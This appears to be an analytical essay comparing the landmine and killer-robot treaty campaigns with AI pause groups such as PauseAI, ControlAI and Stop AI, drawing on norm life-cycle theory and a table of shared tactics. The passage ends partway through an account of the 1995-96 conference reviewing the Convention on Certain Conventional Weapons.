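# Landmine and killer-robot campaigns as models for AI pause activism

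## Humanitarian disarmament and the theory of how norms spread

Since 2023, activists in several countries have asked governments for an international pause in artificial intelligence (AI) development, meaning that no one would develop systems more capable than a set limit until agreed conditions are met. PauseAI is among the most visible of these groups. Some of them also want a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities in nearly all domains. There is no treaty for either a pause or a ban.

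Earlier campaigns have won international bans on weapons. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organizations (NGOs), secured its treaty five years after its founding. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a similar coalition, has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013 without getting one. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Judging what pause groups can learn from these campaigns requires knowing how the campaigns worked and how scholars explain their results. Similarities between a pause group and a weapons campaign do not by themselves show that one borrowed from the other.

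### Disarmament for the sake of people

The landmine and killer-robot campaigns both belong to humanitarian disarmament, in which states, civil society and survivors work together for norms and treaties that restrict weapons because of the suffering they cause. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, distinguishes the approach by its purpose, process and provisions.

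Humanitarian disarmament, as Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues describe it in *Humanitarian Disarmament* (2023), puts the security and well-being of people ahead of that of states. NGOs and people injured by the weapons take part in the work alongside diplomats. In *Ending Civilian Suffering*, Docherty (2013) identified three kinds of provision in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which are weapons that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. States that join agree to stop using, producing, transferring and stockpiling the weapon, to remedy past use by measures such as clearing mined land and assisting survivors, and to cooperate in carrying out the treaty. By the International Human Rights Clinic's count, 94 states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines under the Mine Ban Treaty, and 32 have finished clearing their land.

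Docherty contrasts these treaties with what she calls security disarmament, such as the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993). Those conventions also ban whole classes of weapon, but governments negotiated them mainly to remove a threat to one another. The United States and the Soviet Union held bilateral talks on chemical weapons alongside the multilateral ones. Other agreements between rivals only cap numbers, as the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did for military equipment. In such bargains, each side accepts limits because the other does, so the deal fails if either stays out. A humanitarian treaty can start without the main military powers, and states that never owned the weapon can join it and press others to follow.

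Docherty places the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) between the two types. Decisions in the CCW, the Geneva forum for weapons restrictions, need consensus, and delegates talk about balancing military against humanitarian considerations.

Docherty writes as a participant as well as a scholar, having worked for the NGO Human Rights Watch and taken part in the cluster munitions negotiations. She also teaches at the clinic that produced the 2026 guide. She grants that her types sometimes overlap, since a security treaty can spare civilians and a humanitarian one can make states safer. A pause on AI would add to the overlap because the groups asking for it base their case on harm to people, while the governments they address also see advanced AI as a source of national power.

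### The campaigns from 1992 to 2026

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Six NGOs found the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. |
| 1995 | CCW members ban blinding laser weapons before any army has fielded them widely. |
| 1996 | CCW members tighten their rules on landmines but do not ban them. |
| 1997 | States sign the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa. The landmine campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, share the Nobel Peace Prize. |
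| 2008 | 107 states adopt the Convention on Cluster Munitions. |
| 2013 | NGOs launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. |
| 2017 | 122 states adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. |
| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Activists found PauseAI. |
| 2025 | The UN General Assembly votes 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to urge CCW members to complete their discussions on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". |
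| 2025–26 | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty. |

Soon after the Ottawa signing, Williams, in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, saw the treaty as proof that small and middle powers can work with civil society on humanitarian problems, and that governments and activists need not be adversaries. This view has influenced campaigners ever since. States can also leave the treaty, as the last row of the table shows.

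### The norm life cycle

The best-known scholarly account of how such prohibitions spread is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), published a year after the Mine Ban Treaty. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and divides a norm's life into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. Finnemore and Sikkink belong to the constructivist school of international relations, which explains what states do partly by their shared ideas about proper conduct, alongside military and economic power. The school is central to the discipline. Finnemore reports in *When Old Constructivism Was New* that seven of the eleven most-cited articles in the journal *International Organization* were constructivist as of 2024.

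Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications people offer when they depart from one. In the 1990s, for example, the United States explained at length why it felt compelled to keep using landmines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without a norm against them.

Emergence begins with norm entrepreneurs, the people, organizations or states that try to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. Finnemore and Sikkink's example from the laws of war is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were not spoils of war and that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. NGOs can rarely coerce a powerful state, so at this stage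 campaigners mostly persuade. They draw attention to a problem, work through a new or existing organization, and recruit governments. Some deliberately break rules, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences and went on hunger strike. Campaigners usually also need to get the norm written into specific international rules, because until then governments can disagree about what counts as a violation. Domestic movements matter most before the tipping point, when Finnemore and Sikkink find that little changes in a country without significant pressure from inside it.

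During a norm cascade, states adopt the norm quickly, largely because others have, and many do so without a domestic movement pushing them. Finnemore and Sikkink propose three motives. Governments want legitimacy, partly because citizens judge them by what other countries think. They also want to conform to the states they see as peers. Leaders want esteem, both from others and in their own eyes. Campaigners then move from persuading the first states to praising those that join, criticizing those that hold out and checking whether members keep their word. After the first Geneva Convention, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and published reports of violations.

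Internalization is the stage when people stop arguing about the norm. For example, few now ask whether medical personnel should have immunity in war. Norms are internalized largely through professional training, so campaigners have reason to get a rule into military manuals, law courses and ministry routines, where officials will follow it out of habit.

Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many new norms never reach a tipping point. The recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty suggest that a norm can also cascade without being internalized. According to the International Human Rights Clinic, all five governments cited national security. Offering a justification indicates that they still recognized the norm, but they did not take it for granted. Once the threat from Russia grew, they weighed the norm against security and gave it up.

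### The one-third threshold and critical states

The tipping point between emergence and cascade is the part of the theory that matters most to a young campaign. Finnemore and Sikkink use two cases to estimate that a cascade rarely starts before about one-third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, gave women the vote between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. About 60 states, again close to a third, supported a landmine ban by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by December. A third of the United Nations' 193 current members would be about 64 states.

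Adoption means somewhat different things in the two cases. Adopting women's suffrage meant changing a country's election law, while adopting the landmine norm in May 1997 meant declaring support for a treaty that did not yet exist. A pause campaign that counted sympathetic statements would reach 64 much sooner than one that counted national laws, and it is unclear from the estimate which count is right. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a treaty's entry into force may mark critical mass, but this fits their own example poorly because the Mine Ban Treaty entered into force in March 1999, more than a year after the rush of signatures.

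It also matters which states adopt the norm, not only how many. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the goal of the norm is compromised without it. France and Britain were critical to a landmine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. The French and British decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela carried weight across Africa and beyond. Campaigners do not need every critical state, since the United States refused to sign and the landmine norm cascaded anyway. For AI, the criterion applies first to the few countries where companies develop the most capable models, above all the United States and China. It is harder to say how many of these countries an AI ban could do without than it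 was for mines.

### The campaigners' tools

Scholars of these campaigns use the term "framing" for how norm entrepreneurs name and present an issue so that an audience understands it in a particular way. In his 1998 study of the landmine ban, the political scientist Richard Price described campaigners circulating graphic images of mine injuries, which moved the discussion from the military usefulness of mines to the harm they do to people such as farmers and children.

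Price also introduced the term grafting for attaching a new prohibition to a norm people already accept. The prohibition on chemical weapons held up partly because people associated them with poison, which the laws of war had already forbidden.

Scholars disagree about how far skilled framing can carry a campaign. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued that campaigns spread across cultures especially well when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and when the chain from cause to injury is short. Price, in contrast, argued that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons and that their special status came from history and politics and owed little to anything intrinsic to gas. Finnemore and Sikkink report both positions and lean toward Keck and Sikkink's on landmines, because that ban spread so fast. The disagreement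 matters for AI because the path from training a model to injuring a person is long and, for the gravest harms that pause groups fear, still hypothetical.

Stigmatization goes further than framing in that campaigners try to make a weapon, technology or activity so disreputable that association with it is socially or politically damaging. Garcia credits the landmine and cluster munition processes with creating a moral stigma from the start, and with changing the national security calculation that had favored keeping such arms.

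Small groups seldom get this far without a gatekeeper organization, an established body whose adoption of an issue gets it taken seriously. In weapons policy, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch have been gatekeepers. Sweden and Switzerland, for example, began to pursue a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The Red Cross took up the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings on the medical, technical and legal questions. Human Rights Watch later supported the ban too, and it followed in 1995.

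Procedure can decide the outcome as much as argument does. Under a consensus rule, a proposal fails if any participating state objects. According to the International Human Rights Clinic, Russia has used this rule in the CCW to block progress toward a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners respond to a blocked forum with a venue shift, moving the negotiation to a forum with more favorable rules. When the CCW failed to agree on cluster munitions, Norway and like-minded states negotiated the 2008 convention outside it, just as the Ottawa Process of 1996–97 had produced the Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW. However, the states that blocked the old forum are free to ignore the new one.

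### What the theory cannot predict

Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that scholars had good statistical evidence that tipping points occur, but no theory of why and no criteria for predicting where, when or how. They offered the one-third estimate and the idea of critical states as tentative hypotheses. They built the life cycle by induction from existing studies and illustrated it mainly with women's suffrage and the laws of war, where the norms had largely been adopted. After any cascade, one can find a date before which adoption was slow, so testing the threshold's reliability would also require campaigns that reached a third of states and then stalled. The article contains almost none.

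The 2017 nuclear weapons treaty shows how the norm life cycle can support opposite conclusions. Docherty (2018), in *A 'light for all humanity'*, describes the treaty as the latest step in humanitarian disarmament. The 122 countries that adopted it make up nearly two-thirds of the UN's membership, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A reader of the theory could conclude either that the norm has tipped and the holdouts will feel growing pressure, or that the critical states are missing and the goal is out of reach.

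Later scholars have tried to specify the conditions for success. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared campaigns from landmines to nuclear abolition and identified high policy uncertainty, a chance to reframe the issue, significant resources and strategic partnerships as key conditions. Krause presents this assessment as preliminary, but a campaign can check for these conditions before it begins, which is an improvement on waiting to see whether a third of states adopt the norm.

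Finnemore and Sikkink discuss one clear failure. Many of the people who organized against slavery and for women's suffrage also ran a powerful international campaign for temperance, which never reached a tipping point. By Keck and Sikkink's argument, one reason is that drinking seemed to lack an innocent victim. Norms against alcohol and tobacco gained strength once the public learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and secondhand smoke. But that explanation came long after the outcome was known. The temperance organizers used much the same methods as the suffragists, and the model provides no basis for predicting in advance that temperance would be the cause that failed.

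## What pause groups have taken from disarmament campaigns

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has borrowed openly from earlier disarmament campaigns. Its *2020 Campaigners Kit* reminded activists that moving negotiations to other venues had produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another* describes a panel at which campaigners discussed the landmine ban as a possible blueprint for a nuclear one.

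Pause groups have left much less evidence of this kind. They often cite weapons treaties, but mainly to show that governments can ban a dangerous technology. They turn to scholars of social movements and to climate activists for advice on how to campaign. Their closest working link to disarmament is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has campaigned on autonomous weapons since at least 2015.

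### The main groups

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is older than the other groups. Its March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable system. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused NGOs and with AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. FLI is best known for open letters, but it also commissions polls and produces films. Its 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence has drawn more than 134,000 signatures, by FLI's count.

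The 2023 letter prompted others to organize. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that the letter inspired the group's name and that FLI is now its largest single funder. PauseAI has since grown into a federation of groups in more than 15 countries, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. PauseAI's members protest, write to politicians and meet them, and call for a pause secured by a binding international treaty.

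PauseAI US makes the same demand but is a separate organization with its own leadership. Holly Elmore, who previously worked on wild animal welfare, founded it after reading the FLI letter. In the Future of Life Institute's *Holly Elmore*, she says she did so because she saw an approach that nobody was trying. The group trains volunteers to lobby their own members of Congress. It reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers.

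ControlAI, also founded in 2023, grew out of the AI startup Conjecture. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it concentrates on persuading people inside institutions and holds no demonstrations. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* calls for national laws against developing superintelligence, followed by a treaty once enough countries have acted. In a pilot campaign of less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians, over a third of those ControlAI had briefed, publicly supported its position.

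Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore told Goldman that she expelled them because they wanted to break the law in protests. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI more intelligent and economically productive than any one person across all domains. It says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

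### PauseAI's proposal

PauseAI (2024) set out which systems it wants to stop in a proposal dated 9 October 2024. The pause would cover the training of any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, and a system would count as more powerful if it met any one of these tests:

- It has more than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- Its training uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic that a computer performs.
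- Its developers expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* argues that a pause is easier to win than other regulation because it leaves alone the products people already use and enjoy. This argument is weaker now that companies have released many systems that go well beyond GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. A pause at the GPT-4 level would stop companies from training replacements for products with very large numbers of users.

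PauseAI wants leaders to agree the treaty at a successor to the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023, and wants every UN member to sign it. A new agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would have to approve both the release of models and any training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters as an example, a thousandth of the limit for the pause itself, so developers of many smaller systems would also need permission. To catch cheating, governments could track specialized chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centers and chip factories, and reward whistleblowers.

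PauseAI's proposed pause has no end date. Training above the limit could resume only if developers could guarantee that a system was safe, and then only under strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that aligning AI with human intentions may be impossible, in which case it would never allow such training. Its pause could become the permanent ban that Stop AI wants. The groups differ more on what to do with existing systems. Stop AI would have governments destroy every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and would later lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup>.

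Any fixed limit on computing will become less effective as hardware and training methods improve. PauseAI suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and, if superintelligence becomes trainable on consumer hardware, limiting advances in chips. The Mine Ban Treaty required nothing comparable because it could ban a manufactured object without limiting what engineers published.

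PauseAI is less consistent about which countries must take part. Its proposal asks for all UN members, but its feasibility page argues that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, would pause the most advanced development, because China and the rest of the world seem "pretty far behind". PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes treaties that a small group of countries starts and others join later. The same page also describes a route without a treaty, in which one company with a near-monopoly in the chip supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC or ASML, stops supplying the industry. Of these approaches, only the treaty started by a small group of countries resembles the Ottawa Process.

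### The treaties that pause groups cite

PauseAI also makes its most direct reference to humanitarian disarmament on the theory-of-change page. It argues that governments can ban superhuman AI by treaty because they banned blinding lasers and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, in the same way. This borrowing is documented but limited, since PauseAI cites the outcome of the laser campaign but not how the Red Cross and others achieved it. The remark about small groups of countries only partly fits the laser ban, because two states began the effort but the ban needed consensus in the CCW.

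The feasibility page has a longer list of precedents: the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, the conventions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and environmental warfare, the Outer Space Treaty, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the IAEA and the 2005 UN declaration against human cloning. PauseAI also mentions the abolition of slavery as a reform that succeeded against strong economic incentives. The biological and chemical conventions are Docherty's examples of security disarmament. The list omits the Mine Ban Treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the 2017 nuclear weapons treaty, although NGO campaigns were central to each.

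The omission is easier to understand given how PauseAI uses the list. An earlier version of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* advised volunteers to inspire hope by pointing out that AGI is not inevitable and that governments have banned technologies before. Any successful ban serves that purpose, whether NGOs campaigned for it or diplomats negotiated it among themselves.

Other advocates of a halt prefer nuclear precedents:

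- Elmore points to the NPT's offer of help with civilian nuclear energy for countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and asks how a pause treaty might share the benefits of AI in a similar way. She also raises the possibility of a central research body like the IAEA or CERN, the European physics laboratory.
- ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, proposes a "trust but verify" regime. He argues that governments could monitor advanced AI because, like nuclear weapons, it requires a large and traceable industrial process.
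- Stop AI wants governments to track computer hardware as they track supplies for building nuclear weapons.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that has drafted an agreement against superintelligence, takes the most from the NPT. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft's opening article follows Article I of the NPT.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, refers to earlier arms control and nonproliferation agreements in its preamble. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, covers nuclear missile agreements, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions, and the Montreal Protocol.

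These choices suit the drafters, who need to detect secret training runs and hold rival powers to an agreement. Nuclear treaties offer far more experience of both than the landmine ban does. Unlike humanitarian disarmament treaties, the NPT lets the recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons while other members renounce them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also drawn on other precedents. Its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies. In its published answers to questions, FLI gave the example of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments with recombinant DNA and agreed rules for others. Scientists had already halted such experiments themselves, without a treaty. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, has compared AI with human cloning and bioweapons, according to Nextgov's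 *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024). In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he defended the loose wording of the 2025 statement by arguing that legislators had agreed they needed to ban child pornography even though experts had not yet settled the definitions.

### Where the campaign methods come from

PauseAI explains its methods most fully in the 2026 essay by da Rui and Fournes. They draw on Bill Moyer, a social movement strategist who argued that lasting movements need people in four roles. Citizens give a cause mainstream legitimacy, Reformers work within institutions, Rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance, and Change Agents organize the public. Da Rui and Fournes see PauseAI as a Change Agent and place ControlAI and MIRI among the Reformers. PauseAI holds protests to show how large and serious its support is, and avoids the defiant style of a Rebel.

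Pause groups follow Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, in holding that politicians notice a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. From Mark and Paul Engler they take the "moment of the whirlwind", a sudden surge of participation after a triggering event, which only an already organized movement can use. They draw on Hahrie Han's work when they emphasize developing members' skills over turning people out for single events, and they credit the civil rights organizer Ella Baker with an earlier form of this approach. They also rely on Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. McAdam found that among accepted applicants, ties to other participants and earlier organizing experience were better predictors than strength of belief of who went and who withdrew.

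Neither the essay nor its bibliography mentions the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear weapons or killer robots. Da Rui and Fournes discuss only one earlier international prohibition, the moratorium on human cloning, which they contrast with an AI pause. They argue that governments reached the moratorium without strong public pressure, but that the incentives to develop AI are so strong that a pause needs an organized constituency.

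Da Rui and Fournes expect holding out to become harder as more countries regulate AI, and they want to prepare leaders to sign when their peers do. Finnemore and Sikkink described much the same mechanism in the "norm cascade" stage of their norm life cycle. Da Rui and Fournes do not cite them, however, and could have reached the same conclusion by thinking about why politicians follow one another. Their own example is a fund manager who stays close to the rest of the market because clients forgive losses that everyone shares.

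Stop AI draws more on civil resistance and climate protest. Its proposal cites a study by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth and concludes that active peaceful protest by 3.5% of a population has a very high success rate at overthrowing a tyrannical government. Stop AI wants to change a policy rather than overthrow a government, but it applies the finding to its own campaign by calling the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. It also credits Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads, with stopping new oil and gas licenses in the United Kingdom. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) also makes the comparison with Just Stop Oil and adds Extinction Rebellion.

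Two organizers also have backgrounds in environmental activism. Reichstadter had taken part in climate and abortion-rights activism, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. A profile by PauseAI US (2024) describes its organizing director, Felix De Simone, as a veteran of environmental campaigns. A member of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, compared AI activism with the climate movement in Waging Nonviolence (2025), writing that climate activists had turned scattered concerns into a global call for action and that AI activists had not yet done so.

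### People and organizations active on both issues

Methods can also pass between movements through people who work in both, even if nobody records where an idea came from. The main example is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015. Two years later it helped promote *Slaughterbots*, a short film about lethal autonomous drones. FLI says the film launched in Geneva at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted during CCW talks. FLI's *Special Newsletter* (2021) promoted a sequel, endorsed the Red Cross's call for a treaty and announced a panel with speakers from the Red Cross and the killer robots campaign. In September 2026 FLI cosponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin that November.

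By March 2023, FLI had years of experience with expert letters on weapons, but it named different precedents for the pause letter. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, discussed the letter alongside the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists on the US atomic bomb project argued in 1945 against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Expert appeals therefore predate humanitarian disarmament, and FLI's record shows only that it used them on both weapons and AI.

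Stuart Russell has been involved in both weapons campaigns and pause activism. Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013 asking him to support a new campaign against killer robots. By then he had spent more than a decade working on verification for the treaty banning nuclear tests. He presented *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, advised on the pause letter and, in February 2026, gave the keynote at PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament. He would have been well placed to pass on lessons from the weapons campaigns, but his involvement does not establish that he did.

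Contact between the disarmament and AI fields has grown in 2026. In June, a commentator for the British defense think tank RUSI who had spent much of their career on nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation warned of the threat from superintelligence. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that laureates and other experts meeting in July called for a treaty against the reckless integration of AI into nuclear weapons operations. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* includes lethal autonomous weapons in its examples of uses to prohibit. The pause groups had already chosen their original methods by 2024, so none of this explains that choice.

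### Marking the tactics

Shared tactics are not enough to show that pause groups borrowed from disarmament campaigns, because campaigns with no connection to disarmament use such tactics too. In *ICBL (1999) Report by Human Rights Watch*, Faure-Brac's notes on how other movements could apply the landmine campaign's process list expert studies, lobbying, speaking with one voice and using prominent military officers for credibility. Pause groups have close equivalents. For instance, PauseAI controls its chapters' messaging, and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, backed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

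In the table, a tactic is a "documented borrowing" only if a pause group cites a disarmament precedent for it. It is a "carried practice" if the same organization has used it in campaigns on both weapons and general AI.

| Tactic | Use by pause groups | Mark | Evidence for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty demand | PauseAI and PauseAI US want a treaty to pause AI. ControlAI and Stop AI want international bans. | Documented borrowing | PauseAI cites the blinding laser ban as a reason to think an AI treaty possible. |
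| Stigma | PauseAI protests outside AI companies partly to put their reputations at risk. | Resemblance only | PauseAI justifies this by the effect on customers, investors and recruitment, and cites no weapons campaign. |
| NGO coalition | PauseAI organized a London march in February 2026 with groups that focus on present harms. | Resemblance only | Da Rui and Fournes name no disarmament coalition as a model. PauseAI itself is a federation of its own chapters. |
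| Expert letters | FLI published letters in 2023 and 2025. PauseAI's German chapter gathered 152 professors' signatures for a statement on red lines. | Carried practice | The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015. |
| Survivor testimony | PauseAI's French chapter collected more than 70 testimonies for a campaign on jobs. | Resemblance only | Da Rui and Fournes describe these as campaign content and do not mention weapons survivors. |
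| Street protest | PauseAI holds lawful marches. Stop AI blocks entrances. | Resemblance only | Da Rui and Fournes cite Moyer and Tilly. Stop AI cites Chenoweth and Just Stop Oil. |
| Parliamentary pledges | ControlAI asks lawmakers for public support. PauseAI's French chapter sought pledges from candidates in municipal elections. | Resemblance only | ControlAI presents its plan as something no one had genuinely tried, and names no disarmament campaign. |

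The treaty demand has the most generous mark, because PauseAI would probably have made it without the precedent of the ban on blinding laser weapons. PauseAI argues that a treaty is needed because no company or country will stop for long while its rivals continue. It uses the laser ban to make the request look achievable.

The NGO coalition could also be counted among the practices that pause groups took from disarmament campaigns. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) worked alongside Stop Killer Robots, which has more than 300 member organizations according to its *About Us* page, and in March 2026 FLI published a declaration from a broad coalition on AI. But working with one coalition and later assembling another is weak evidence that the first served as a model, particularly since the declaration covered AI in general.

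PauseAI US takes stigma further than PauseAI by criticizing individuals. Landmine campaigners directed most of their stigma at a weapon and the governments that kept it. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's essay, PauseAI US's development director, Alvaro Cuba, defended Elmore's Twitter posts as a way to confront people with the group's belief that advancing AI capabilities is "personally and morally wrong". Other commenters, including people who favor a pause, objected that Elmore's attacks on named individuals were unfair and made it harder to work with the group.

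Survivor testimony least resembles its counterpart in the disarmament campaigns. Landmine survivors could describe the injury that a treaty would prevent. The French testimonies come from a campaign about employment, which PauseAI uses to draw people into a conversation about catastrophic risk. The catastrophe that the pause is chiefly meant to prevent has not happened, so it has no survivors to describe it.

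## The case that the landmine model can restrain AI

Pause groups have taken little from the landmine campaign, but they could still follow it. The argument for doing so begins with how unlikely a landmine ban once looked. Almost every army kept anti-personnel mines, and Williams (1999) recalls in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* that most governments and militaries called a ban utopian. Yet governments signed one within about five years of the campaign's launch, over the objections of the United States and without the support of Russia or China.

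### How campaigners won the landmine ban

*A Global Ban on Landmines*, Williams's (1997) speech at the signing ceremony, describes how the campaign began with people who cleared mines and fitted victims with artificial limbs. They had concluded that this work would never be enough unless they got rid of the weapon. Mines had also disrupted the programs of refugee, development and children's organizations, so groups with different interests had a common reason to join. A handful of groups started working together in late 1991 and formally launched the campaign in October 1992.

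The coalition had no secretariat or central office. Williams says this was deliberate, so that each organization had to find its own way to contribute and could not leave the work to a headquarters. Members met regularly to agree on strategy, then campaigned in whatever way suited their country. Williams also says that members relied on fax and telephone in the early years and did not fully switch to e-mail until well into 1996, contrary to the popular belief that e-mail held the coalition together. According to the Nobel Prize website's profile, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, the steering committee expanded in 1996 and 1997 to include campaigns from Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa. By 1999 the coalition had more than 1,200 member organizations in 80 countries. It could therefore lobby many governments at once, often through people who had seen the damage mines cause.

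Those people also supplied evidence that governments lacked or had not published. Field hospitals run by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recorded mine injuries, and human rights groups documented casualties in Cambodia. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) compiled the main estimates of the time. Mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month, and about 900 of them died. A mine that cost $3 to buy cost between $200 and $1,000 to clear. United Nations teams removed about 85,000 mines in 1994, while armies and armed groups laid between 2 and 5 million new ones. The figures were rough, but they supported a ban because they implied that clearance could never catch up while armies kept laying mines.

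Campaigners combined these figures with photographs and survivors' stories. The stories connected the totals to particular people and made it harder for officials to discuss mines in purely technical terms. They also helped shape the campaign's demands. At the treaty negotiations, the landmine campaign argued that survivors needed more than surgery and artificial limbs, and states accepted its proposal for help with survivors' social and economic reintegration.

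With this evidence, campaigners could get governments to ask whether any army could use mines without killing civilians. Armies had long treated mines as a lawful way to protect positions and borders, and judged them by how well they did so. But the victim sets off a mine, so the mine cannot distinguish a soldier from a farmer, and it can remain active for decades after a war. The ICRC study cites a UN estimate that mines are at least ten times as likely to harm civilians after the fighting as to harm soldiers during it. The campaigners' argument relied on a rule that militaries already accepted, that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026), an article by a master's student at Peking University, describes the result as a shift from "military necessity" to "humanitarian taboo".

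Campaigners also tried to shift the burden of proof to governments. Duck of Minerva's *Reversing the Burden of Proof* (2012) reports that practitioners often spoke of making governments show that a weapon did not cause significant humanitarian harm, so that advocates no longer had to show that it did. The article describes this shift as a pivotal part of successful weapons campaigns, including those on landmines and cluster munitions. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova, 2018) argues that in both cases NGOs moved decisions about weapons from a closed circle of commanders and arms control diplomats into public debate.

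The campaign and the ICRC put pressure on governments in different ways. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, point out that the campaign could publicly criticize particular governments. The ICRC has to stay neutral, but its staff included professional officers who worked with armed forces and could reach officials whom NGOs often could not. Maslen and Herby worked for the ICRC and attended the final negotiations, so they are well informed but not detached. Pressure within countries mattered too. Belgium passed the first national ban before any treaty existed. In France, according to Kamnerdrat, the NGO Handicap International caused enough public anger about civilian injuries to change the government's position. France was one of the mine producers whose support Finnemore and Sikkink considered critical.

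### From a failed conference to a treaty

The campaign first had a chance to change international law at a conference to review the CCW, which met in several sessions between September 1995 and May 1996. The ICRC complained that many governments wanted the rules to fit the mines they already owned. Because decisions needed consensus, the conference only added restrictions on how armies could use mines. It defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person came near or touched it, and the ICRC feared that governments would evade the rules by claiming that a mine had some other primary purpose.

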